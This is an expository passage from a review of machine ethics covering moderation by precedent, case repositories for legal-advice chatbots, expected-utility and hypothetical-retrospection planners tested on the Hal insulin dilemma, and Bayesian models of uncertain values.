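The gains are large, but the evidence from people is limited. Their gain of 23.3 points on r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. A strict correction for testing five groups would also require a p-value below 0.01. Three of the language model's results meet that standard (0.004, 0.006 and 0.006), but the strongest human result is at the limit (0.010) and the rest are above it.

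The guidelines were also at a disadvantage in the toxicity task because both groups had the same guidelines, while the precedents came from each group's own ratings. A reviewer couldn't learn from the guidelines how people who have been targets rate posts differently from people who haven't. Precedents also give examples of posts rated 2 or 4, and the difference is hard to convey in a list of warning signs.

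A fairer comparison would test precedents against rules written from the same past decisions. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) moves toward this by extracting the unwritten criteria behind moderation decisions on Reddit. It also confirms that models prompted with a community's rules reach only moderate accuracy and struggle most with rules beyond the familiar ones against incivility and hate speech. This makes it more plausible that the published rules leave out much of what moderators know.

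Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, used eleven prompts to ask language models whether to approve or remove comments. The standard deviation of scores across prompts was about 7 points for a small model and 3 points for a larger one from the same family. A better prompt might therefore have narrowed Chen and Zhang's gap, though probably not by 20 points.

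### Does the vote have to be binding?

After marking the precedents, each person gave their own verdict, which could differ from the vote. In four of the five groups, the binding vote was significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written guidelines, but these free verdicts were not. Chen and Zhang conclude that people need to be held to the precedents they select, because just reading similar cases does not help enough.

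This reading is reasonable, but they compare each method with the guidelines and do not directly test the vote against the free verdicts. Even if one method beats the guidelines significantly and another does not, the difference between the two methods may not be significant.

The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where the binding vote brought no significant gain but the free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's leniency explains this. Its moderators tend to leave comments up even in ambiguous cases, such as stories that look invented, so there may be less for precedents to clarify. This could explain why the vote did poorly, but hardly why the free verdicts did well. People judged only 30 comments from this community, so chance may have affected the results.

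Chen and Zhang compared 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 retrieved cases and found no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy, although their abstract describes larger numbers as beneficial. For people, they simulated the smaller numbers by discarding all but the closest few precedents. Accuracy was erratic with one or three cases. It stopped improving at three to five in some groups, but was still rising at ten in r/Games. A community without correct answers to test against can't find its own best number, so it is safer to retrieve too many cases than too few.

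### Tests from 2026

Chen and Zhang never gave reviewers the rules and the precedents together. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, did this with two models, Jev and Laya, which read text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. Each model had to pick the rule that a post broke, or answer that it broke none. Mazzoni and Failla first supplied the complete rules, then added the five most similar past decisions while keeping the possible answers the same. The percentages of exactly correct answers were:

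| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Wider Reddit test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev improved in all three tests, so precedents can add information even when a model has the full rules. Laya gained little on Reddit and remained poor on Facebook's policy, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the model. The absolute scores were also low. Half the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a program that always answered "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. On the wider test set, Jev scored below 50% with rules alone and only slightly above it with precedents.

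A larger system comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform also known as RedNote. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a moderation system that could follow policy changes without retraining. Their dataset contains 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. The team used 40,000 of these as precedents. For a new post, the program retrieves the 16 closest precedents and classifies the post by a vote of their labels.

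Each stored case has its own minimum similarity and is counted as a vote only if the new post reaches it. Cases whose risk is only implicit get a higher minimum, so that harmless posts on the same topic aren't judged harmful because of them. If no case qualifies, the program sends the post to a human reviewer. This avoids the awkward rule in case law grounding under which a rejected case can determine the outcome.

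People change the policy by relabelling old cases. In the experiment, new exceptions altered the correct label of 10,000 posts. The system's average recall, meaning the share of posts at each risk level that it identified correctly, fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while the strongest competing method's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. But relabelling takes a lot of human work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels.

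Lu and colleagues also tested what to embed. The system found 64.6% of the risky posts in a balanced sample when it embedded their raw content, 72.5% when it embedded a language model's summary, and 85.2% when it embedded a structured description that quotes the most suspicious phrases and states the post's main claim, topic and type of expression. The team trained a model to write these descriptions, using 100,000 posts annotated in the same format. How cases are encoded therefore still matters, as it did for SIROCCO, although a model now encodes each new case. Chen and Zhang embedded comments unchanged, so their retrieval may have room for improvement.

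### Building a repository where no decisions exist

Moderators have archives of decisions, but no comparable archive exists for many questions that people ask chatbots. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to create one, with legal advice as its example. OpenAI funded the project through a programme for democratic input to AI.

The team began with 33 seed cases, many from a Reddit community where people ask for legal advice. In one, the owner of a company whose free mobile games have millions of users across the United States asks what its legal strategy should include. The company makes money from in-game purchases, advertisements and selling users' data, which it discloses in its terms of service.

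A chatbot could respond in several ways, and the team wrote templates for five:

- Warn that the question may violate the content policy.
- Decline and recommend a professional.
- Give general advice.
- Give specific advice that names relevant laws.
- Ask a follow-up question.

In August 2023, 20 legal experts, most of them practising lawyers in the United States or Britain, met in six small online workshops. They discussed which responses would be acceptable for a member of the public and which facts would change their minds. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether minors played, what kind of data it sold, what its terms of service said and whether its advertisers also collected data. Feng and colleagues count 28 such dimensions across the workshops in a poster about the project.

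These dimensions resemble the factors in the logic of precedent, except that they don't inherently favor a particular outcome. An expert can say that the users' ages matter without deciding whether the presence of children calls for a more detailed answer or a referral to a lawyer.

GPT-4 then rewrote the seed cases along the dimensions. It produced three versions of the game company's question that differed in what the advertisers did:

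- The advertisers collect no data.
- They collect data but don't share it with the company.
- They collect data and share it with the company.

Members of the public were to rate how appropriate each type of response was, and how likely it was to harm them or others who asked the same question. They could also correct confusing cases. Suppose they accepted specific advice in the first two versions but preferred a referral in the third. The set of cases would then show that shared data changes which response they prefer, which a principle like "be careful with legal questions" does not show.

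According to the project's undated page at the University of Washington, the public ratings are a pilot with results still to come, and retrieving cases for new questions is future work. The workshops led to a fuller study, *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), in which experts raised concerns about confidentiality, liability for bad advice and the unauthorized practice of law.

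Members of the team have since worked on tools that use cases to improve written rules. With *PolicyCraft* (2024), people discuss and vote on whether a community should allow a specific action, regardless of its current policy, and revise the policy based on the discussion. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) lets a group draft rules for a language model while testing how it behaves under them.

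*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to bots in online communities. When somebody proposes a new instruction for a bot, the system generates situations that might expose a flaw in the instruction or a disagreement among members. Participants in an experiment found these situations more useful than standard test cases for finding both, and six communities on the chat platform Discord then used the system for five days. All three tools lead to written rules, which govern what people in a community may do in PolicyCraft and how a language model behaves in the other two.

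### Cases against written principles

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo gives the fullest argument for using cases to guide language models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay written mostly in 2024, compares AI developers with legal theorists. Both want to constrain a powerful decision-maker in situations that nobody foresaw, and both must use language to do it.

Caputo mainly criticizes Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. A model compares pairs of answers against a list of written principles, and the developers use its preferences to train another model. Caputo accepts that this has worked remarkably well. But a principle such as "be fair" does not specify what counts as fair in a new situation, so the model has to rely on how people used the word in its training data. Precedents narrow the possible meanings by showing which decisions people considered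 fair.

People can also agree about a case when they can't agree on principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a shared conclusion that people reach for different reasons. One person may want special protection for children's data because children cannot give meaningful consent, and another because parents should decide. They can approve the same response to the game company without settling which reason is right.

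Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so an analogy needs some account of which similarities matter, and the cases alone don't supply one. Sunstein partly concedes this problem, but replies that broad principles constrain judges even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize people by force. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes appealed to the general welfare, and Sunstein thinks a fuller comparison with precedents would have restrained him. But Holmes used an analogy too, which weakens the example, since a judge who wants a particular result can choose convenient precedents as easily as convenient principles.

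Caputo raises a similar problem about the case repository. Because experts chose the dimensions, the cases vary only in ways that lawyers already consider important, and people outside the profession have no say in what makes two cases alike. Caputo would let a language model generate variations more freely and have the public deliberate about them. This would broaden participation, but the model's variations would reflect its training data. Members of the public might also not think to ask whether advertisers share data with the company, so it seems better to add their suggestions to the experts' list than to drop the list.

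Caputo recommends combining the two approaches. People would choose principles and then judge sample cases to show what they meant by them. If people with different principles chose the same outcome, that outcome would become a fixed point for later decisions. Higher-ranking principles would protect minorities, who could otherwise lose every vote. Feng, Chen and Zhang also present cases as a supplement to constitutions, and Caputo has begun working with their team since writing the essay.

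The experiments only partly support combining rules with precedents. Jev clearly did better with both than with rules alone, but adding the text of the rules to precedents did not help. When Mazzoni and Failla kept the possible answers the same, Jev's accuracy in the three tests was 72.5%, 58.3% and 50.9% with precedents alone, and 71.1%, 58.2% and 50.8% with the written rules as well. The precedents seem to have contained nearly everything useful that the model could get from the rules.

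Rules still serve purposes that such a test does not measure. They defined the violations that moderators were looking for. A community can also announce a rule before anyone has broken it, when there are no precedents to retrieve.

### What agreement with past decisions shows about ethics

In the moderation studies, an answer is correct if it agrees with somebody's earlier judgment. The moderators of r/Games may remove an advertisement for a game server because it is off-topic, which has little to do with right and wrong. Even for r/AmItheAsshole, the test was whether moderators had removed a comment, not whether the person who told the story had behaved badly.

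In the toxicity task, the two groups could give the same post different average ratings, and Chen and Zhang's scoring would count both as correct. That makes sense if the aim is to filter posts for people with different experiences, but it doesn't show whether one group notices a harm that the other overlooks.

The experiment at Xiaohongshu shows that a program's agreement with a policy does not make its decisions ethical. The content of the 10,000 relabelled posts stayed the same, and the program followed the old and new policies almost equally well. A platform could use that flexibility to protect people from abuse or to silence women who complain about it, and the program could be highly accurate in either case.

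Agreement has some moral value. If two people post the same insult, removing only one post is unfair, and precedents can make such unequal treatment less common. Someone who appeals a removal can also ask which earlier cases counted against them. Mazzoni and Failla warn, however, that retrieved precedents may reproduce past bias and inconsistency. Recording where each precedent came from makes the bias easier to find, but someone still has to correct it.

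People need a way to reject a past decision. Kuo and colleagues draw on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. A judgment that conflicts with a well-supported principle may be mistaken. Case law grounding treats past decisions as a reliable source of truth, so it has no step for rejecting them.

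## Uncertain outcomes: Jeremy, Utilibot and the lost insulin problem

A nurse or a household robot often can't predict the effects of an action as reliably as a moderator can predict that a removed comment will disappear. Past cases are of limited help, because a decision that turned out well may have been a reckless gamble. Designers of ethical machines have usually handled this uncertainty with expected utility. Two early examples are Jeremy, a simple advice program, and Utilibot, a plan for a home robot. More recently, researchers have looked for an alternative, because many philosophers think expected utility gives bad moral advice about risk.

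### Jeremy's moral arithmetic

Jeremy, a program from 2004, is named after Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who thought of ethics as "moral arithmetic". Anderson, Anderson and Armen describe their program in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). For each action, and for each person it affects, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure, which the program scores from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable). The user also chooses one of three levels of likelihood, which count as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it recommends all of them.

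Suppose somebody wants to hold a late party, and the neighbour is a surgeon who has to operate in the morning. The user might enter these estimates for holding the party:

| Person | Pleasure | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Surgeon | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Surgeon's patient | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.2 |

If cancelling would very likely disappoint the host a little and affect nobody else, it scores −0.8, so Jeremy recommends the party.

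The patient's row shows that Jeremy's scale cannot represent a small chance of a disaster. A tired surgeon's mistake could be fatal, but the worst available score is −2, which the surgeon's bad night also gets. The lowest likelihood is 0.2, so a one-in-a-million risk counts as much as a one-in-five risk.

Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version of such a program might apply utilitarianism better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and consider every possible action. They gave up on the theory because it could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Their later programs, which learn from experts' decisions, have no separate number for likelihood. In their medical adviser MedEthEx, for example, a score of −2 for the duty to avoid harm means an action "will likely cause severe harm" that somebody could have prevented,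 so the user has to judge what counts as likely before the program starts.

### Utilibot, a robot that would maximize health

Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, proposes a robot that would mop floors, make tea, clean the kitchen counter and watch over the health of one person. The design has four main parts:

- The User Network estimates the person's state of health.
- The Environment Network estimates the dangers in the home, such as a wet floor or carbon monoxide.
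- The Decision Network adds the robot's possible actions and the utility of each outcome.
- The Planner treats the whole problem as a Markov decision process and searches for the best policy, which specifies what to do in every state the robot might enter.

The first two parts are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. In the User Network, one arrow runs from high blood pressure to stroke, because high blood pressure makes a stroke about four times as likely. Others run from stroke to its signs, such as numbness or a change in the heart's electrical activity. When a wearable sensor detects such a change, the robot can reason backwards from the sign to its cause and raise its estimate of the probability that the person is having a stroke. Cloos uses dynamic networks, which repeat the diagram for successive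 moments so that the robot can also predict how the person's health will develop.

The robot needs a planner because the best action often depends on what comes later. Mopping is harmless unless somebody walks across the floor before it dries. The robot could ask the person whether they will be in the kitchen in the next 20 minutes. Asking helps the robot choose a safer time to mop, and a planner that looks several steps ahead can include that benefit in its calculation, even though the question does not directly improve anyone's health.

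Cloos measures utility on a scale from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 104°F (40°C) might score −800. Cloos argues that this avoids arbitrariness, since an ideal blood pressure or a fatal temperature is a biological fact. But numbers used to calculate expected utility also determine which gambles are worth taking. Consider a treatment that kills nine patients in ten and restores the tenth to perfect health:

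0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 1,000 = −800

On this scale, the treatment would be exactly as good as leaving the fever untreated. If it killed slightly fewer patients, the robot should recommend it. Cloos gives −800 only as an illustration, but we can't get a better number from biology, because someone has to judge how large a risk of death is worth taking to treat a fever.

A network can also leave out an important possibility. If the robot detected a stroke, it would call an ambulance, give chewable aspirin, administer oxygen and send the person's vital signs to the hospital. Cloos calls these actions non-threatening, but aspirin can worsen strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, so doctors scan the patient before giving it. Even a perfectly accurate probability of stroke would not help if the network treated all strokes alike.

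Cloos designed Utilibot but did not build it. The paper "sketches a potential implementation" and reports no working software or tests. It assumes that other research projects would provide the robot's ability to move, see and handle objects. The first version was to work in a laboratory full of sensors. A second would deal with unreliable sensors and measure pleasure and pain, and a third would consider two people instead of one. Tolmeijer and colleagues could still count the design as an implementation, because their survey includes systems that a paper describes in enough detail for somebody to build.

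### Should Hal take the insulin?

A dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman shows what expected utility can and can't settle. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla, also diabetic, has some in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to go in and take it. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon brought the dilemma into machine ethics, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) added probabilities to it.

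In their simpler version, a delivery of insulin will arrive in two hours. During each hour that Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.6, so he survives both hours with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, it may not be enough for him, and she may turn out to need it. These are the probabilities of each outcome:

| | Hal takes it now | Hal waits two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0.16 |
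| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both die | 0.10 | 0 |

Kolker and colleagues give each death a value of −10, so the expected utilities are:

Take it now: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.10 × (−20) = −5

Wait: 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4

Hal could also wait an hour and then take the insulin if he is still alive. That gives 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8, which is slightly better than waiting both hours but much worse than acting at once.

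An absolute ban on theft implies instead that Hal should wait. The calculation counts theft only for its effect on who lives. Taking the insulin now scores 3.4 points higher than waiting, so if a designer added a penalty for stealing, any penalty above 3.4 would reverse the answer. The designer would have to decide whether a theft is worse than about a third of a death, and few people have a considered opinion on that.

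### Objections to expected utility

Critics often object to putting every harm on one scale. Kolker and colleagues point out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions. They also object that there is no clear or agreed method for choosing such numbers for utilitarian robots such as Utilibot.

Another complaint concerns small risks of disaster. Hansson (2007) observes in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that risk analysts normally treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equivalent to one certain death. Many people would take more trouble to avoid the possible catastrophe, and Hansson thinks an ethical method should allow for such caution. He acknowledges that expected utility does not require deaths to add up in this way. A designer could count 1,000 simultaneous deaths as more than 1,000 times as bad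 as one death. But under expected utility, the designer could not give a rare catastrophe more weight than its probability warrants.

Other critics think that expected utility gives remote catastrophes too much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions small probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If deaths simply add up, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people is as bad as eight certain deaths, so a machine should let seven people die to prevent it. No single adjustment will satisfy both these critics and those who want rare disasters to count for more.

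Expected utility calculations also leave out how a risk came about. A motorcycle racer and a spectator may face the same chance of injury, but only the racer has agreed to it. Hansson lists consent, voluntariness and justice among the considerations that the standard calculation omits. In the insulin case, Carla's 25% risk of death counts the same as an equal risk to Hal, although Hal would be imposing her risk on her without asking.

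Hansson's most original complaint is that people don't stand by these calculations after an accident. A company whose factory has exploded almost never says that the explosion was an acceptable part of a policy that maximizes total utility. It either regrets its failures or blames somebody else. But companies have legal and commercial reasons not to say this even if it is true, which weakens the evidence. Hansson also notes that official investigators ask how to prevent a similar accident, not whether the original decision was defensible. That is a sensible division of labour, and it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

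Simply replacing the calculation with absolute rules would not help. If a rule forbade every action with any chance of killing somebody, nobody could drive to work. A designer could forbid only actions whose risk exceeds some threshold, but would then have to choose the threshold. If the threshold rises with the action's benefits, the rule starts to look like utilitarianism again.

### Judging a decision from each possible future

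Hansson's alternative is hypothetical retrospection. Before deciding, a person imagines looking back from each important possible outcome and asks whether the decision was morally acceptable. Ideally, they choose an option they could defend whatever happens.

This differs from trying to avoid regret. Someone who declines to invest their savings in a risky company may regret it when the company booms, but still think the decision was right given what they knew. In Hansson's procedure, people judge a past decision only by the information available at the time and the values they held when deciding.

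Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. The building never catches fire, but the owner can still defend the purchase because the alarm might have saved lives. Suppose instead that there is a fire, and the owner wishes he had also bought a much more expensive sprinkler system. He may still have been right not to buy it, because a fire was very unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments. Whatever happens, the owner can point to the other possible outcomes he had to consider when he decided.

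Sometimes every option could lead to a future in which choosing it would be hard to defend. In that case, Hansson recommends choosing the option whose worst such future is the least unacceptable.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the idea into a program. They explain it with a choice, also from Hansson, between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. The program recommends the coin because somebody who tosses it and loses can still say that the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, while somebody who took the apple has no such defence.

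For each action and each of its possible outcomes, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable. It then compares arguments for different actions. An argument for action A attacks an argument for action B if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did B's outcome violate a moral principle that A's outcome did not?
- Was B more likely than A to violate that principle?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether B's outcome had lower utility than A's, and whether B had lower expected utility. An attack means that the person who chose B could have avoided the wrong and had reason to expect it. Like Jeremy, the program accepts verbal estimates of likelihood, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take 12 percentage points.

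The program selects an action whose arguments escape all attacks, if there is one. Otherwise, it selects the action least likely to end in an outcome under attack. The 2025 paper calls this probability the action's non-acceptability and adds it up over the moral theories that apply.

In the simple insulin problem, suppose that utilitarianism and the ban on theft have equal priority. If Hal waits and dies, the utilitarian attack succeeds because he and Carla might both have lived if he had taken the insulin, and waiting had the lower expected utility. If he takes the insulin and Carla dies, the utilitarian attack fails. She might have lived if he had waited, but taking the insulin had the higher expected utility, so the risk was justified at the time. The ban on theft produces an attack on every outcome of taking the insulin, since all of them involve theft.

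| | Attacked on utilitarian grounds | Attacked for theft | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal takes it now | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hal waits | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

Under this method, Hal should therefore wait, although waiting will probably kill him. Taking the insulin scores worse because the theft is certain, while Hal's death is only 84% likely if he waits. The severity of each wrong doesn't affect the totals, which would stay the same if a death counted as −10,000 instead of −10.

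Anyone who finds this verdict absurd can rank utilitarianism above the ban. The method then blocks the attack based on theft, because the higher-ranked theory favours taking the insulin, so Hal may take it. If the ban ranks higher, he has to wait.

### Planning with several moral theories

The program from 2023 evaluates single actions, and a person must supply their possible outcomes. Many real decisions involve a series of steps, and according to Kolker and colleagues, most earlier planners in machine ethics either assumed that every action has a known result or maximized expected utility. One exception, by Umberto Grandi and colleagues, accounts for uncertainty about what others will do and can plan optimistically, pessimistically or to avoid blame, but it doesn't use probabilities. Another framework, by Justin Svegliato and colleagues, finds the policy with the highest ordinary reward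 among those that satisfy a single moral principle. If no policy satisfies the principle, the framework returns no policy.

For problems with several steps and several moral theories, Kolker and colleagues define a multi-moral Markov decision process. It has eight parts, ⟨S, A, P, s₀, H, M, C, L⟩. The first five come from ordinary planning:

- S is the set of possible states, and A is the set of actions.
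- P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another.
- s₀ is the starting state.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the problem ends.

An ordinary Markov decision process also has a reward function, which gives each step a single number. The multi-moral version replaces it with three parts:

- C is a set of moral considerations. Each specifies what to record about a step, how to combine the records when the future is uncertain, and which results are preferable.
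- M is a set of moral theories. Each uses considerations from C to determine when one argument attacks another.
- L ranks the theories and allows ties.

The planner can record considerations in different forms for different theories. For utilitarianism, it records gains and losses in well-being and averages them, weighted by probability. For the ban on theft, it records only true or false, and a policy counts as theft if any possible course of events includes stealing. The planner therefore never has to convert thefts into an equivalent number of deaths. But a higher-ranked theory always takes priority over a lower one, so, unlike methods that use credences, the ranking can't express partial confidence in a theory.

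Kolker and colleagues also define a version for machines that have a job to do. It adds a goal, a cost for every step and a limit on the expected cost. The limit lets an ethical system managing a company's investments donate to charity for a while and still pursue its goal. Otherwise, the system might keep donating until the company went bankrupt.

The planning algorithm works as follows:

1. It explores possible states outward from the start, guided by rough estimates of how well each consideration could turn out.
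2. It works backward from later states to earlier ones, calculating what each action can be expected to achieve under every consideration.
3. It discards policies that exceed the cost limit, and policies that are dominated, meaning that another policy is at least as good on every consideration and better on one.
4. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle and no promising states remain unexplored.
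5. It lists every possible course of events under each surviving policy, compares the arguments, and chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If several tie, it picks the cheapest.

In the simple insulin problem, waiting an hour and then taking the insulin is a dominated policy, because it involves a possible theft, as taking the insulin at once does, but has lower expected utility. The algorithm discards it before comparing any arguments.

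### What the planner chose

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a more detailed version of the dilemma. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and each step takes ten minutes. Hal dies with probability 0.6 at every step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he is arrested and forced to wait with probability 0.2. Once he has taken her insulin, she dies with probability 0.1 at each step until he can replace it. He can also leave money, which covers the cost of the insulin with probability 0.7 if the amount is large and 0.1 if it is small.

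The team divided utilitarianism into two theories, one concerned only with Hal's well-being and one only with Carla's. They ran each combination of theories five times on a 2020 MacBook Air and averaged the running times:

| Theories | Choice | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 | 53.0 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 | 66.4 |
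| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Hal and a ban on theft without compensation, both above Carla | Steal and leave a large amount | 0.147 | 77.0 |
| Carla only, with a cost limit | Compromise | 0 | 52.1 |
| Carla and a ban on theft, with a cost limit | Compromise | 0 | 62.5 |

In the two runs with a cost limit, Hal's goal was to get insulin, and the planner chose the policy within the limit that was best for Carla. Adding the ban made no difference, presumably because every policy within the limit involved a chance of theft.

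The choices look sensible, but the main decision was close. In the published scores, stealing improves Hal's expected score from −10.21 to −8.93 and lowers Carla's from 0 to −1.10. If a death still counts as about −10, stealing kills Carla about 11% of the time and saves Hal about 13% of the time, since he usually dies before he can get the insulin.

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the non-acceptability of 0.109 in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their own rules seem to exclude this. An attack on Hal's behalf would require a policy that gave him a better chance, and the planner chose the same policy even when his well-being had priority. The figure matches the probability that Carla dies. The ban raises the non-acceptability by 0.128, which matches the probability that Hal lives long enough to steal. The ban decided the simple version,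 where the theft was certain, but it matters little here because the theft rarely happens.

All runs took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem was small. The planner examined 243 to 271 of the 286 combinations of state and time, and compared only four or eight policies at the end. Because the number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially, Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm only for small problems that require close ethical scrutiny.

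### Does retrospection answer the objections?

When utilitarianism is the only theory and utility is measured on a single scale, retrospection always selects the same action as expected utility. An attack requires an alternative with higher expected utility, so nothing can attack the action whose expected utility is highest. Any other action has at least one outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action, so it is always open to attack.

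In the main test case of 2023, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before an exam, and the library detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending it raises the student's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, but uses the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they find out. If passing counts as 1 and discovery as −1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, and the program recommends it. If discovery counts as −5, the expected utility is 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for saying nothing, and the program does not recommend it. The arguments explain each choice, but calculating expected utility alone would have led to the same choices.

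The 2023 program can avoid a common scale by sorting utilities into classes, where a higher class always takes priority over a lower one. This can express the idea that no number of apples is worth a holiday. But it makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse because, as Kolker and colleagues warn, a higher class takes priority however remote its probabilities are. If discovery belongs to a higher class than passing the exam, a one-in-a-million chance of discovery is enough to stop the library from recommending the book.

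Using several equally ranked theories also avoids a common scale, but it creates another difficulty. The procedure's second question is only whether one action was more likely to violate a principle, not by how much. Suppose that stealing the insulin gave Hal a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, that waiting gave him none, and that stealing killed Carla half the time. Waiting would have a non-acceptability of 1, because Hal would always die and stealing would have given him a slightly better chance. Stealing would have a non-acceptability of only 0.5, so the planner would steal, even though the expected utility of waiting is −10 and that of stealing is about −15. Retrospection gives far more weight to a tiny probability in this case than the method it was meant to improve on.

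Hansson's own procedure does not have this flaw, because a person judges how acceptable each option looks from each future and can take the probabilities into account. Its rule for hard cases also differs from the program's. Suppose one option has a 1% chance of an unforgivable outcome and another has a 60% chance of a mildly wrong one. The program adds up the probabilities and picks the first option because 0.01 is lower than 0.60, whereas Hansson compares the worst future of each and picks the second. His rule allows the caution about rare disasters that he thought risk analysis lacked, but a programmer would need a way to measure how unacceptable each future is.

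The program could take account of consent if a designer wrote a theory in which imposing risks on people without asking them is objectionable. The formal definition allows such a theory, but none of the insulin experiments includes one.

The program's clearest advantage is in explaining decisions. If someone objects after a bad outcome that another action would have avoided the wrong, the machine's operator can reply that the other action was more likely to violate a different principle. Both can then check the probabilities and the ranking of theories behind that reply. They would have much less to discuss if they had only two totals, −5 and −8.4, to compare.

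A designer could repair the program by weighting each attack by how serious the wrong was and how much the alternative would have reduced its probability. The planner would then no longer risk Carla's life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving Hal. But the designer would have to specify how serious a theft is compared with a death, which is the judgment the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

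## Uncertain values: Bayesian models of people's moral judgments

If a designer doesn't know how bad a theft is compared with a death, the machine can treat that weight as one more unknown, like whether a patient has fallen, and infer it from what people say and do. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) takes this approach. It makes people's ethical preferences part of the hidden state of a partially observable Markov decision process, so the agent has to work out what is right from indirect evidence.

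### When is it worth asking?

Their first test problem comes from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, and its name, "cake or death", from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake a cake for one person or kill three people. It doesn't know which of these is right and gives each a probability of 0.5. The scores are:

| | Baking is right | Killing is right |
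|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 |

The agent can also ask a companion, whose answer settles the matter. The expected scores are:

Bake: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Kill: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Ask, then act on the answer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Asking carries no penalty in this example and raises the agent's best expected score by 0.5, so the agent should ask as long as any penalty for asking is less than 0.5. More generally, if p is the probability that baking is right, the answer raises the best expected score by the smaller of p and 3 × (1 − p).

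Under that formula, an agent that is 95% sure killing is right would kill three people rather than ask a question that lowers its score by 0.1, because the answer is worth only 0.05. This happens because the scores include no penalty for killing people wrongly. If a wrongful killing scored −100, the answer would be worth 2.85. An agent asks at the right times only if its designer has already told it how bad each mistake would be.

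The same calculation works for the care robot outside the bedroom. With a 0.155 probability of a fall, it should go in if the patient scores a needless intrusion at −5 and stay out if the patient scores it at −20. If the robot assigns equal probability to these two kinds of patient and can't ask, its best choice is to go in, with an expected utility of about −12.1. Knowing which kind of patient it had would raise the expected utility to about −10.6, a gain of 1.5 for this one alarm. The robot could use the answer again at every later alarm, so it should probably ask the patient before an alarm occurs.

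Abel and colleagues' other problem is closer to the topic of uncertain values. A robot's owner sends it to fetch an object from a burning room, and the robot doesn't know whether the owner cares more about the object or the robot. The short route leads through the fire, which destroys the robot 70% of the time. The long route is safe for the robot, but 5% of the time the object burns before the robot reaches it. Asking the owner reduces the robot's reward by 0.5. They conclude that the robot should ask first whenever there is a fire.

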